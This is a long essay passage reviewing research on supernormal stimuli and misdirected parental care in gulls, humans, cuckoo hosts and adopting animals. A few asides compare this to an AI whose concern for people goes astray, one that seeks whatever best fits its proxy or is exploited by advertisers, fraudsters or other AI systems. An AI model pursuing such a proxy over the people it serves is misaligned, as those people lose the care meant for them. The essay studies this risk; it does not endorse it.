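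Chicks peck to beg for food, and their parents feed them. *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication* notes that the number of pecks and the rate at which parents feed their chicks are highly correlated. Velando, Kim and Noguera (2013), in *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, found that chicks' begging depended strongly on the size of the spot, even within its natural range. In an experiment described in *Families on the spot* (2009), researchers enlarged the red spot on one member of each of several pairs of yellow-legged gulls, and the partners doubled their feeding effort. The food went to the chicks in the nest, so exaggerating a cue can increase care for the usual recipients when no substitute is present.

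### Lorenz's baby schema

Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist who worked with Tinbergen, applied the idea of sign stimuli to people. In 1943 he proposed that certain features make a person see a creature as cute and want to look after it. He called the set of features the *Kindchenschema*, or *baby schema*. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, translate his list:

- a relatively large, thick head
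- a braincase that dominates the face, with a domed forehead
- large eyes, set below the middle of the skull
- short, thick limbs with large hands and feet
- a rounded body
- a soft, elastic surface
- round, protruding cheeks

Lorenz later added clumsy movement to his list of infant features. The list omits the small nose and mouth that many later researchers include, and he based it on looking at examples, not on measurements.

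In Lorenz's drawing of the schema, which is still widely reproduced, only the human pair compares young with adult. The other pairs set a jerboa beside a hare, a Pekinese beside a hound and a robin beside a golden oriole, all adults, though the drawing is usually presented as a comparison of young animals with adults. He held that a young animal is cute only to the extent that it has the features on his list, and that dolls and adult animals with those features would have the same effect. So from the beginning, his theory tied care to cues and predicted that some care would go to the wrong recipients.

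Kawaguchi and Waller complain that researchers have since used the term "baby schema" in two ways. Some apply it to any infant face and compare infant faces with adult ones. Others treat it as a matter of degree and compare faces that have more or less of it. Experiments of the first kind have shown, for example, that people react faster to a target that appears where an infant's face has just been. But they can't show whether an exaggerated infant face would draw a stronger response than a real one, because that requires comparing faces that differ in degree.

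### Making an infant's face more infant-like

In the standard experiment of this kind, published in 2009, Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of infants, changing the width of the face, the length of the forehead, and the size of the eyes, nose and mouth. Adults then rated how cute each face was and how much they wanted to take care of the baby. According to Kawaguchi and Waller, the versions with wider faces, larger foreheads, bigger eyes and smaller noses and mouths received higher ratings on both questions than the unaltered photographs and the versions altered in the opposite direction.

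People rated the enhanced photographs higher than the originals, but an enhanced picture of an average baby may still resemble some real baby with a large forehead and big eyes. The result therefore doesn't establish that people prefer an exaggerated infant to a real one. To show a supernormal response in the strict sense, an experimenter would have to exaggerate the features beyond the range of real infants and find that the ratings kept rising. Glocker and colleagues also took their list of features from an earlier study in which people rated photographs of infants for cuteness, so it is not very surprising that enhancing those features raised the ratings.

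Unlike gull chicks, people don't respond to the simple sum of the features. Several studies have found that eye size alone poorly predicts how cute people find a face, and some of the effect appears to come from the face as a whole. One study used ratings to identify which features mattered instead of choosing them beforehand. The infants rated as cuter had wide foreheads, small chins, round features and big smiles. Lorenz's list doesn't include a smile, which is a sign of how the baby is feeling as well as of its age.

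Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, applied Glocker's method to pictures of people, dogs and cats. They asked children aged three to six to rate the faces and tracked their eye movements. Altering the faces affected the ratings, and the children looked longer at the more infant-like version whatever the species.

But "infant-like" here means like a human infant. In the original photographs, Borgi and colleagues found that eye width averaged 0.19 of face width in human babies and 0.17 in adults. The ratio was 0.15 in kittens and 0.16 in adult cats, and it did not differ between puppies and adult dogs. By this measure, giving a kitten bigger eyes makes it slightly less like a kitten. A child who prefers the altered picture is applying a standard drawn from human faces to an animal that does not fit it, which is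 a clear case of a response extending beyond its likely target.

Lorenz thought this response was inborn, but the evidence from children is mixed. In one study, preschool children's judgments of cuteness closely matched those of adults, though even a three-year-old has had plenty of time to learn from picture books and toys what people call cute. Babies of three and a half and six months looked longer at adults than at other babies. One group of researchers found that children aged seven to ten already preferred infants to adults, while another found no such preference until the age of 13 or 14 in girls and about two years later in boys.

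### Puppies, reptiles and cars

*Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*, by Golle and colleagues (2013), tested whether people judge the cuteness of puppies and babies by the same standard or by two standards that happen to agree. It used a method from the study of vision. Someone who stares at a waterfall and then at the bank beside it will see the bank drift upwards, because the visual system has adapted to the falling water. Similarly, people who had just looked at very cute babies found the next baby less cute than they otherwise would have, and those who had looked at less cute babies found it cuter. Pictures of puppies had much the same effect on judgments of babies. Golle and colleagues concluded that a common mechanism registers cuteness in both.

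This result comes closest, among the laboratory studies of people, to showing displacement. A cute puppy made the real infant seem less appealing. However, the change was in how people judged a photograph, and a plainer puppy made the infant seem more appealing. This is far from showing that a parent would neglect a child because of a dog.

Other experiments tested infant features in adults and animals as well as babies. In an experiment by Little, people found babies, adults and cats cuter when their faces were altered to look more infant-like. Kruger showed people unaltered pictures of young birds and reptiles. Participants saw the young of species that need parental care as more infant-like than the young of species that don't, and were keener to interact with them. The animals included gulls, penguins and crocodiles, whose looks can hardly have evolved to appeal to humans. In Barbary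 macaques, however, baby schema in the face did not predict how cute or young the monkeys looked to people, though it did predict how healthy and female they looked.

The effect extends to objects. Kawaguchi and Waller cite work by Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011) on cars, and designers have taken an interest in the effect for other products, including the faces of social robots. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* applies the concept to names and AI avatars, and defines baby schema as infant-like features in language as well as in pictures. A car can't want care or benefit from it, so a buyer who finds one cute has responded to features that carry no information about need. But the buyer presumably knows that it is a car, and can still find it cute without treating it like an infant.

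Much less is known about whether other animals respond to infant features in this way. Marmosets learned to press a lever to see a model cast from a two-day-old infant. Chimpanzees did not work for pictures of infants in a similar task, although in another study they looked longer at infant faces than at adult ones. Their interest dropped when the experimenters removed the infants' distinctive colouring, and they relied more on colour than on face shape to judge age. Kawaguchi and Waller knew of no study testing whether particular facial features affect how much care a non-human animal gives its young or whether it abandons them.

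They suggest that great sensitivity to baby schema may be unique to humans. Human infants are especially helpless, and people other than the parents have long helped to raise them. If that explains the sensitivity, caring for other people's babies would not be an error, because selection would have favoured a readiness to care for them as well as for one's own. Only the responses to puppies, crocodiles and cars would be misdirected.

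### Brain responses to infant faces

Brain imaging might offer firmer evidence than ratings, which people can adjust to sound kind. Kringelbach and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces while people looked at faces. Infant faces, unlike adult ones, produced a specific response in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to process reward. Glocker and colleagues showed altered infant faces to childless women in their twenties. The more infant-like faces produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that is also involved in reward.

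A second research group ran two similar studies with mothers in their twenties to forties and found no difference in brain response between faces with more and less baby schema. The researchers thought that parenting experience might explain why their results differed from the first group's, but nobody has established that mothers, who do most of the caring, react less to exaggerated infant features. Evidence is mixed on whether parents and non-parents respond differently to infants.

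Even a consistent result would not show that people are willing to care for the baby. The nucleus accumbens also responds to food and money, so activity there suggests that a face is pleasant or worth looking at. To learn whether people would give up sleep for the baby, researchers would have to observe what the same people do outside the scanner.

### From a rating to a feed

An infant's looks may affect the care it receives. Langlois and colleagues (1995) found that mothers of more attractive infants were more affectionate and playful with them, while mothers of less attractive infants tended more towards routine caregiving. Premature infants whom nurses rated as attractive thrived better in hospital. An early study reported that physically abused children had older-looking facial proportions than other children their age.

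These findings concern how adults actually treated children, which makes them stronger evidence than ratings alone, but none comes from an experiment that changed a baby's face and measured the mother's response. A premature infant may look better because it is already healthier, in which case the nurses' ratings would predict its progress even if the nurses treated every baby identically. The difference that Langlois and colleagues found was also mainly in the manner of care. A plain baby who is fed and washed but played with less is still being cared for, and its mother has not redirected her care to a substitute.

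For animals, the best evidence comes from shelters, where dogs that more often make "puppy dog eyes" find homes sooner. The expression therefore appears to influence a commitment that lasts years. This evidence doesn't show how well the new owners treat the dog afterwards, or whether the owners' children get less attention because of it.

In 2015, Golle and colleagues came closer to measuring what people would give up to provide care, by asking about adoptions and donations instead of cuteness. The preference for cuter infants did not depend on the infants' species or ethnicity. The adoptions and donations were hypothetical, though, so a participant could be generous to a puppy without taking anything from a child. Viewing times have a similar weakness, because people give up almost nothing by looking at a picture for an extra second. They still have some value, since mothers whose attention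 goes more readily to infant faces also tend to interact better with their own infants. But that again links a response to babies with care for a baby, and does not test care for a substitute such as an animal or a product.

An experiment on displacement would need recipients who compete for a limited resource, such as time or money, over weeks or months. Brood-parasitic birds provide roughly that arrangement in nature, but tests on people usually last minutes. Human care also has to outlast the features that Lorenz described. *Eye Size Affects Cuteness in Different Facial Expressions and Ages* cites several studies in which people found children less cute as they grew older. Parents still feed and house children who lost their round cheeks and domed foreheads years ago, so something other than those features must keep that care going.

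## Field experiments on birds that raise cuckoos

Birds that host a brood parasite spend weeks caring for unrelated young, so their behaviour shows the burden of misdirected care, which ratings of photographs cannot. Reed warblers are among the best studied of these hosts. Puzzlingly, they often throw a foreign egg out of the nest but feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own.

Some biologists explain this by evolutionary lag, meaning that the hosts would do better to reject the chick but have not yet evolved the means. Others think that hosts and parasites have reached an equilibrium in which accepting the chick is the host's best option. Further selection should remove the error if the hosts are lagging, but not if they are at an equilibrium. Developers can usually train a system for longer, so if an AI's concern goes astray in the same way, knowing which explanation is right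 would help predict whether more training would correct it.

### Strict about eggs and lax about chicks

*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how the common cuckoo gets other birds to raise its young. The female visits a nest in the late afternoon, while the host is still laying. She removes one egg, lays her own in its place and leaves within ten seconds. Her chick hatches first and, when it is a few hours old and still naked and blind, pushes the host's eggs out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves.

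Davies and Michael Brooke put model eggs into reed warbler nests to find out what the warblers notice. The warblers rejected models unlike their own eggs at 69 per cent of nests, but accepted 97 per cent of the models that resembled them. They rejected a good match more often if it appeared at dawn, when warblers lay, than in the afternoon. They rejected every egg that appeared before they had started their own clutch. When the experimenters set a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection of matching eggs rose to 56 per cent. Warblers therefore judge an egg by its appearance and by other evidence that a cuckoo has visited, roughly as the acceptance threshold model predicts.

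Birds that nest in holes or feed their young on seeds are unsuitable hosts for cuckoos, and they seldom reject odd eggs. This suggests that egg rejection evolved as a defence against cuckoos, and that species cuckoos have never exploited will sit on almost anything egg-like in the nest.

Davies and Brooke found that hosts of the common cuckoo accepted any foreign chick in the nest. Nearly all warblers with a cuckoo chick therefore make the mistake of feeding it, but most warblers never have one. Cuckoos laid in about 6 per cent of reed warbler nests across Britain, though at Davies's fenland sites they laid in 22 per cent in 1985 and 9 per cent in 1986.

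The difference in how reed warblers treat eggs and chicks also bears on whether a more capable carer would correct its mistakes. A reed warbler can learn what its own eggs look like and act on small differences. It also has the eyesight and memory to tell a cuckoo chick from a warbler chick, but does not use them to do so.

### How one chick gets a brood's worth of food

Warblers accept the cuckoo chick because it is in their nest, but it is much bigger than a warbler chick and needs far more food to survive. Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested whether its size alone made warblers bring it that much food. They replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick as heavy as a cuckoo chick, and the warblers fed it less than they feed a cuckoo chick.

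The chicks' calls explained the difference. A lone warbler chick calls about once every three seconds, and a whole brood about 3.6 times a second. The thrushes and blackbirds called about once a second, while a cuckoo called up to 5.6 times. When the experimenters put a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush and played cuckoo calls, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would a cuckoo. Playing a recording of a warbler brood had the same effect.

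In 1999 the same three biologists published a fuller account, in which they measured how begging changes with a chick's need and how parents respond. Warblers set their feeding rate by the open mouths they see and the calls they hear. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth to show, so it compensates with its calls. Kilner told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, that the team had wondered whether cuckoo chicks had a special trick for extracting care, but found that they "just tap into the existing rules".

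Those rules work well among a warbler's own young. A warbler chick would gain little by calling as fast as a cuckoo, because it would make all the effort itself but share the extra food with its siblings, whereas a cuckoo keeps all the food its calls bring.

Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, studied a Japanese cuckoo that deceives its hosts visually. Its chick also clears the nest and begs alone. The chick has a patch of bare skin on its wing, coloured like the inside of a mouth, and displays it when a parent arrives with food. According to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*, the patches do not look much like open mouths, but the hosts seem unable to tell the difference in a dim nest. When the researchers painted the patches black, the chicks got less food.

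### An adequate stimulus or a supernormal one

Whether a cuckoo chick is a supernormal stimulus depends on whether it is compared with a single host chick or a whole brood. Warblers bring one cuckoo about as much food as they would bring an average brood of their own, which is several times what a single warbler chick would get. They bring no more than that, even though they can work harder, at least for a while, when experimenters enlarge the brood. They do feed a cuckoo for longer than they would feed their own young.

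Grim and Honza (2001), in *Does supernormal stimulus influence parental behaviour of the cuckoo's host?*, concluded that selection has adjusted reed warblers' parental behaviour to the needs of an average-sized brood. That fits Kilner's account. The cuckoo calls faster than any warbler brood but gets ordinary parental effort.

Davies suggests that the cuckoo chick does not beg for more because its life depends on the same two adults for more than a month, and hosts driven to feed it faster than they have evolved to sustain might fail before it is independent. The chick therefore benefits from limiting its exaggeration, even though it has no genetic stake in the hosts' future broods. An AI searching for whatever best fitted its proxy would have no such limit, so the warblers' moderate response is less reassuring than it looks.

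It remains unclear whether the colour of a cuckoo chick's mouth acts as a supernormal stimulus. Common cuckoo chicks have brighter, redder mouths than warbler chicks, and biologists once thought such mouths were supernormal stimuli, but the idea lost favour when experiments failed to support it. In *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011) pointed out that those experiments had not accounted for what birds can see, and took bird vision into account when comparing the mouths of hawk-cuckoo and host chicks.

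### Parasites that share the nest

Cuckoos that evict the host's young from the nest are a poor test of displacement, because those young die before the parents can neglect them. Cowbirds, a group of brood parasites from the Americas, are more informative. Their chicks often grow up beside the host's own, so for many days the parents divide a limited supply of food between their own chicks (the target) and the cowbirds (the substitute).

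The parasite chick often gets the larger share of the food. Researchers have proposed that it is bigger and reaches the food first, that it begs more selfishly, or that its mouth is a supernormal stimulus. Lichtenstein and Sealy studied brown-headed cowbirds in yellow warbler nests and favored competition between the chicks as the explanation. On that view, the warblers' own young lose care to a substitute, but the parents do not prefer the substitute. A large warbler chick would presumably also get more food than its smaller siblings.

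Kilner also studied, with Joah Madden and Mark Hauber, why cowbird chicks don't throw out their nestmates. Their field experiments showed that host young can help a cowbird attract more food from the parents. In those nests, the substitute (the cowbird) takes care from the target (the host young) but also depends on the target to keep receiving it. Kilner thinks the common cuckoo can't do this because it is so much larger than its hosts that it would probably starve if it had to share.

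Evidence of a real preference is better once the young leave the nest. Adult birds often attack unrelated youngsters that beg from them. Great spotted cuckoos, which parasitise magpies, somehow avoid this. *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults* reports that young cuckoos survived well after researchers moved them far from the territories where they had grown up. In a further experiment, magpies other than the foster parents provided 43 per cent of the feeds the researchers saw. The paper also cites an older study in which barn swallows raised nestlings of three species but continued to feed only the cowbirds after the young had left the nest.

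The magpies fed these cuckoos outside a nest, so the rule "feed whatever begs in the nest" cannot explain these cases. The magpies were responding to something about the young cuckoos, probably their extravagant begging. But the experiments counted meals that the cuckoos received, and a magpie that feeds a strange cuckoo may still feed its own young as much as before.

### When it pays to reject an egg

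The case for equilibrium is clearest with eggs, because biologists have quantified the mistakes. In 1996 Davies, Brooke and Alex Kacelnik calculated what a reed warbler would gain by rejecting a cuckoo egg that closely matches its own.

A warbler that never rejects eggs keeps all four of its own if no cuckoo has laid in the nest, and loses them all if one has. A warbler that rejects eggs picks the wrong one about 30 per cent of the time. If a cuckoo has laid, the nest holds three warbler eggs, and a warbler that correctly throws out the cuckoo's egg breaks half an egg of its own on average. A rejecter therefore keeps an average of 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75 eggs. If no cuckoo has laid, a rejecter still makes a mistake about 30 per cent of the time and loses 1.2 eggs each time, which leaves an average of 3.6.

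| Policy | Eggs kept, no cuckoo egg | Eggs kept, one cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 4 | 0 |
| Reject the odd one | 3.6 | 1.75 |

If x is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejecting is better when

1.75x + 3.6(1 − x) > 4(1 − x),

which holds when x is above about 19 per cent. Parasitism in Britain is usually well below that, so warblers that tolerate a good forgery are following the better policy, even though the ones that get a cuckoo lose their whole brood.

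Warblers also adjust to local conditions. At Wicken Fen, near Cambridge, parasitism fell from 22 per cent in 1985 to between 2 and 6 per cent in 1995–97, and the share of nests at which warblers rejected badly matching eggs fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Davies considered this too fast for genetic change, which suggests that individual birds changed their behaviour as cuckoos became scarcer. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, published in 2025, examines the same kind of flexibility in hosts whose nests have already been parasitised.

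Not every host fits. The dunnock, a favourite victim in Britain, lays plain turquoise eggs and accepts the cuckoo's pale brown, speckled one. Its parasitism rates are similar to those of hosts that reject, and the mismatch is so obvious that recognition errors can hardly be the reason. Stephen Rothstein made a similar case about the hosts of the brown-headed cowbird in 1975. His calculations suggested that many of them would do much better to reject, so he put their tolerance down to lag. Davies compared tests with badly matching eggs across many species:

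| Hosts of | Mostly accept | Mixed | Mostly reject | Species tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoos | 15 | 17 | 26 | 58 |
| Cowbirds | 27 | 5 | 19 | 51 |

Cowbirds have spread through North America in the last two hundred years as people cleared the forests, so many of their hosts have met them only recently. Evolutionary lag would explain why so many of these hosts accept cowbird eggs. Hosoi and Rothstein added more direct evidence by comparing grassland and scrub species, which have lived with cowbirds for a long time, with forest species, which have not. The old hosts rejected more. Old hosts that lost more young to cowbirds also rejected more strongly, but there was no such relation among the new hosts. This is what we would expect if selection had had time to act only on the old hosts.

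Equilibrium models can produce a similar split, though. As rejection spreads among the hosts that suffer most, the cowbird population falls, and the remaining hosts may then meet too few cowbirds for selection to favor rejection. Davies concluded that both situations occur in nature, which seems right to me. That means a surviving error alone is weak evidence about whether more selection would remove it.

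### Lotem's argument about learning

The egg calculation does not explain why warblers accept cuckoo chicks, because cuckoo chicks are so easy to tell from warbler chicks that a warbler that checked would rarely make a mistake. Arnon Lotem proposed an explanation in 1993. Hosts learn to recognise their eggs from their first clutch, and Lotem asked what would happen if they learned to recognise chicks the same way.

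A simplified version of his model shows the difficulty. Suppose one nest in five has a cuckoo, and a pair raises three chicks from a nest without a cuckoo and none from a nest with one.

1. Parents that feed any chick they find raise 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 chicks in an average season.
2. Parents that learn will memorise the chicks in their first nest and reject anything different from then on. Four times in five, those chicks are their own.
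3. In later seasons these lucky parents feed their own young and abandon cuckoos. Abandoning a cuckoo doesn't bring back the eggs that it threw out, but it leaves time for another attempt, worth perhaps 1.5 chicks. They average 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5, or 2.7 chicks a season.
4. One time in five, the first nest contains only a cuckoo. These parents learn that a cuckoo is what their offspring look like. They then reject their own chicks in every later season and accept only cuckoos, so they never raise any young.
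5. Averaged over the lucky and the unlucky, learning yields 0.8 × 2.7, or 2.16 chicks in each later season. Feeding everything yields 2.4.

Changing the parasitism rate would not make learning the better strategy. Let p be the share of nests with a cuckoo, b the number of chicks from a nest without one, and g the number that a pair can still raise after abandoning a cuckoo. Learners average (1 − p)[(1 − p)b + pg] chicks in later seasons, and parents that feed everything average (1 − p)b. Learning is better only if g is greater than b, so a second attempt after a wasted one would have to produce more young than a successful first attempt. More cuckoos give learners more to reject, but also make it more likely that the first chick they learn from is a cuckoo, and the second effect is larger whenever g is less than b.

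Eggs are different because the cuckoo's egg lies beside the host's own. A first-time breeder whose nest is parasitised learns both kinds, so it will accept cuckoo eggs in future but won't throw out its own. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, had already suggested that acceptance by inexperienced breeders could be part of an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to chicks when the parasite grows up beside the host's brood, so Lotem's model predicts that hosts should recognise chicks mainly in those species. The evidence broadly fitted this prediction. For example, parasitic *Vidua* finches share the nest with their hosts' young and closely copy the markings inside their mouths, which would bring no benefit if the hosts accepted any chick.

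Lotem's unlucky parents are hypothetical, but they would be the purest case of displacement in this literature. They would reject their own young and care only for the substitute, because the substitute was all they had seen when they learned what to care for. The model implies that selection has kept such parents from becoming common by favouring parents that don't learn to recognise chicks at all. If so, the warbler's indiscriminate care protects it from the worse mistake of rejecting its own young.

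The argument rules out only one way of recognising chicks: learning from the first brood and never revising. A host with some innate idea of its own chicks, or one that used a cue that required no memory of them, would avoid the problem.

### Acceptance under threat

Amotz Zahavi suggested in 1979 that some hosts accept a parasite's egg because the parasite would punish them otherwise. Rejecting the egg would be a bad policy if the cuckoo returned, found it gone and destroyed the rest of the brood. Manuel Soler and colleagues reported experimental evidence for this in 1995, in magpies that host the great spotted cuckoo. Hoover and Robinson reported retaliation by cowbirds in 2007. *An offer you cannot refuse*, which applies the idea to a model of disease, accepts that both studies demonstrated retaliation but finds little evidence of it in the many other parasites that manipulate their hosts.

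Critics objected that revenge takes effort and brings the parasite no direct benefit, since the rejected egg is already lost. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* responds to this objection with a model in which hosts can change their behaviour after punishment, so the parasite benefits when they accept its later offspring. The model must explain how such a system could start, because hosts gain from being responsive only if many parasites already retaliate. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* examines retaliation together with "farming", in which a parasite destroys a nest so that the host will start again and the parasite will have another chance to lay.

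Retaliation by cuckoos could not explain why reed warblers accept them. Davies points out that a host that accepts an evicting cuckoo raises none of its own young, so the cuckoo has nothing left to threaten. Magpies can raise some of their own chicks alongside a great spotted cuckoo, so they still have young that a cuckoo could threaten.

Where the threat is real, a magpie that feeds a cuckoo is giving in to pressure, and it would do the same if it were fully informed. It would be odd to call this care misdirected, so such cases should be left out of any count of misdirected care.

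### Hosts that do reject chicks

In *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (2003), Langmore, Hunt and Kilner showed that Australian hosts of evicting cuckoos sometimes reject cuckoo chicks by deserting them. Biologists had long believed that such hosts never rejected the chick, and Kilner remembers the discovery as "a complete shock". *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield’s Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) presents evidence that the cuckoos evolved chicks that mimic fairy-wren chicks because fairy-wrens reject those that don't. Young bronze-cuckoos also adjust their begging calls to the host raising them.

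Reed warblers also turned out to be less tolerant of cuckoo chicks than they had seemed. In *Nestling discrimination without recognition*, Grim, Kleven and Mikulica (2003) proposed that a host might reject a parasitic chick without knowing what its own young look like, by deserting any nest that needs care for longer than a warbler brood ever does. They reported that warblers deserted about 15 per cent of cuckoo chicks. This is compatible with Lotem's model, because a parent that relies on how long care lasts doesn't need to learn what its young look like from its first brood, and so can't learn to recognise the wrong chick.

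The most complete rejection so far comes from New Caledonia, in the south-west Pacific, where the shining bronze-cuckoo parasitises a small songbird, the fan-tailed gerygone. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, highlighted a new finding, that gerygones pick up the living cuckoo chick and remove it. Attisano, Sato and colleagues (2018), in *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*, followed 30 parasitised nests. Fifteen cuckoos hatched, and the parents threw them all out within a day. The researchers never saw a gerygone throw out one of its own chicks.

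That record is more impressive because the cuckoo chicks closely resemble gerygone chicks. Gerygone chicks come in two forms, one bright and one dark, sometimes in the same nest. Alfredo Attisano photographed chicks and used models of bird vision to estimate how they look to the parents. The two forms of gerygone chick differed more from each other than either did from the cuckoo, which fell between them. So gerygones reject cuckoo chicks that look like their own young, while most reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like theirs. A substitute's resemblance to the target is evidently a poor guide to whether it will receive care. Much depends on which checks the carer has evolved to make.

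*Application* (2026), Attisano's summary of his research for a senior degree, also describes how the gerygones' defences fail at every earlier stage. Some pairs attack a model cuckoo near the nest, but they suffer as much parasitism as pairs that don't. The birds can grasp and remove artificial eggs, yet Attisano has never seen them remove a real cuckoo egg, which is about 20 per cent larger than their own and a quite different colour. He suggests that these weak early defences strengthened selection for a good late one.

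Reed warblers show the reverse pattern, with a good defence against eggs and a poor one against chicks. *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds* (Grim, 2006) considers a possible explanation, called the rare parasite hypothesis, in which the good defence can keep the poor one from improving. If hosts remove many foreign eggs, few foreign chicks hatch, and selection has little opportunity to improve the defence against chicks.

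Gerygones are evidence that hosts of evicting cuckoos can evolve to recognise chicks, and the New Caledonian cuckoo's imitation suggests that an arms race is still under way. Both points favour evolutionary lag as the explanation for more tolerant hosts. But they don't refute Lotem, because nobody has shown that gerygones learn from their first brood as his model assumes. They also don't show that reed warblers will evolve to reject cuckoo chicks. Looking back on the Australian discovery, Kilner said that biologists still did not know exactly why reed warblers don't reject them, though she thought they were getting closer.

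### Care under pressure from an exploiter

Much of what is striking about the cuckoo comes from selection on the cuckoo itself, which has adapted to the weaknesses of particular hosts. Cuckoos lay matching eggs in the nests of hosts that check their eggs. Dunnocks don't check, and the cuckoos that use them have not evolved a blue egg like the dunnock's.

An experiment in north-eastern China tested how far those weaknesses are shared. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played begging calls beside barn swallow nests that held swallow chicks. Cuckoos there laid in about 17 per cent of oriental reed warbler nests but very rarely used swallow nests. Male swallows made fewer feeding visits in response to either kind of cuckoo recording, and females did so in response to the calls of cuckoos that warblers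 had raised. This is evidence against the cuckoo's call being a universal supernormal stimulus, which should have increased feeding.

Several limitations weaken this result. The cuckoo recordings were 3 to 6 decibels quieter than the swallow recording, and the team had only one recording of a cuckoo from a swallow nest, made on a phone. In the pooled data, males also fed at a different rate when the speaker played swallow calls than when it was silent, so part of the effect may come from the disturbance. Tian and colleagues also cite contrary findings. Cuckoo calls increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, which live in North America beyond the common cuckoo's breeding range, and the calls of a South American cowbird increased feeding by great tits, which are not among its hosts.

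These experiments suggest that parents of many species will respond to fast, insistent begging, but that a parasite's begging has to evolve further before it works reliably on any one species. This takes many generations, in which the chicks that get more care leave more descendants. Advertisers, fraudsters or other AI systems might put similar pressure on an AI's concern for people if they kept using whatever methods attracted it. In that case the cuckoo is a serious warning, because its chick can take nearly all of a parent's effort for a season without resembling the parent's own young.

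These experiments are weaker evidence that an AI would abandon people for something it liked better. Reed warblers do not go looking for louder chicks, and no host in these experiments created a more appealing substitute for its own chicks. An indiscriminate rule can be almost harmless when nothing exploits it. Birds that nest in holes accept nearly any egg an experimenter gives them, but cuckoos cannot get in to lay one.

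## Case reports of animals that adopt young of other parents and species

Cuckoos have lived off host birds for many generations, and selection has fitted their chicks' begging to those hosts. Animals sometimes also raise young whose ancestors did not live off them. For example, a group of wild capuchin monkeys once raised a marmoset. Cases like this show whether care can be misdirected when the young did not evolve to exploit it.

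### Why animals look after the young of others

*Alloparenting* is care that an animal gives to young other than its own. In adoption, its most complete form, the animal becomes the youngster's main carer. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* notes reports of adoption in 120 mammal species. Biologists still draw on Marianne Riedman's 1982 review of the subject, and most of the explanations they discuss do not involve a mistake.

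The helper may be a relative. A female shares a relatedness of one quarter with her full sister's offspring, so by Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping them if they gain more than four times what she loses. Helping may also give a young female practice. The anthropologists Jane Lancaster and Sarah Hrdy proposed that females who handle other mothers' infants become better at keeping their own alive. The helper may also benefit later. Pied babblers, African birds that breed in groups, sometimes kidnap chicks from their neighbours and feed them, which can add a member to a group that would otherwise shrink. *Kidnapping intergroup young* found that groups that had failed to raise any chicks of their own were more likely to do this, and that kidnappers kept the youngster in 40 per cent of cases.

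Hrdy has also argued that human mothers could not have raised such slow-growing children without help from grandmothers, older children and others. If she is right, looking after a neighbour's baby is not misdirected care.

The remaining explanation is error. Parental care may go to the wrong youngster when a mistake does the carer little harm, recognition is poor and circumstances are unusual. This is hard to establish within a species, because a hidden benefit is always possible. *Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group* (Tokuyama, Toda and colleagues, 2021) describes one adopter who already had two dependent young and another whose own offspring had grown up and left. Neither seems to have needed practice, but the adoptions might have brought some other advantage. When the youngster belongs to another genus, kinship can't explain the adoption and help in return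 is unlikely, which leaves practice and error.

### A marmoset among capuchins

On 3 March 2004, people who put out food for a group of wild capuchins in north-eastern Brazil saw an infant marmoset, at most two months old, clinging to one of the females. An adult capuchin weighs three or four kilograms, and an adult marmoset less than half a kilogram. *Cross-Genus Adoption of a Marmoset (Callithrix jacchus) by Wild Capuchin Monkeys* (Izar, Verderane and colleagues, 2006) describes what happened over the next 14 months.

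The first female, Chiquinha, nursed the marmoset, let it take cracked nuts from her hand and carried it until July. By then she had probably just become pregnant or was about to, and a second female, Dendê, took over. Dendê fetched it when the group gave alarm calls, or when it fell behind and called insistently. In January 2005 the researchers saw it in a nursing position with her, although her youngest living offspring was about three years old and she was probably not producing milk. The rest of the group tolerated the marmoset, and young capuchins played more gently with it than with each other.

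That January, Michele Verderane spent a week comparing the marmoset with Piau, a capuchin observers first saw as a newborn on the day the marmoset appeared. She recorded what each was doing at 30-second intervals. The marmoset was clinging to a carrier in 30 of 470 samples and Piau in 14 of 449. Piau was suckling in three samples and the marmoset in none. Izar and colleagues found no significant difference in maternal care. With two animals and so few events, this is weak evidence that they were treated equally, but the marmoset's care was clearly more than token.

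But the marmoset received the kind of care capuchins give. Marmosets, unlike capuchins, use calls to coordinate feeding with their infants. When the adopted marmoset called for minutes while the group cracked nuts, none of the capuchins visibly responded. It could not make a capuchin's long leaps between trees, and the group once apparently left it alone for five hours. In late April 2005, it came to the feeding site by itself on three days. Observers last saw it on 3 May, when it was almost adult.

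The adoption probably placed little burden on the females. The marmoset was light, people provided food, and Izar and colleagues mention no infant of Chiquinha's own that might have received less care while she carried the marmoset. The case is good evidence that care can reach an unintended recipient, but it does not involve displacement.

The cues seem to have included the marmoset's behavior as well as its looks. It could hold on without support, as a baby capuchin does, and an infant that fell off would soon have lost its carer. Capuchins do not reliably care for small monkeys, and in other regions they eat marmosets of a related species.

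### A dolphin with two calves

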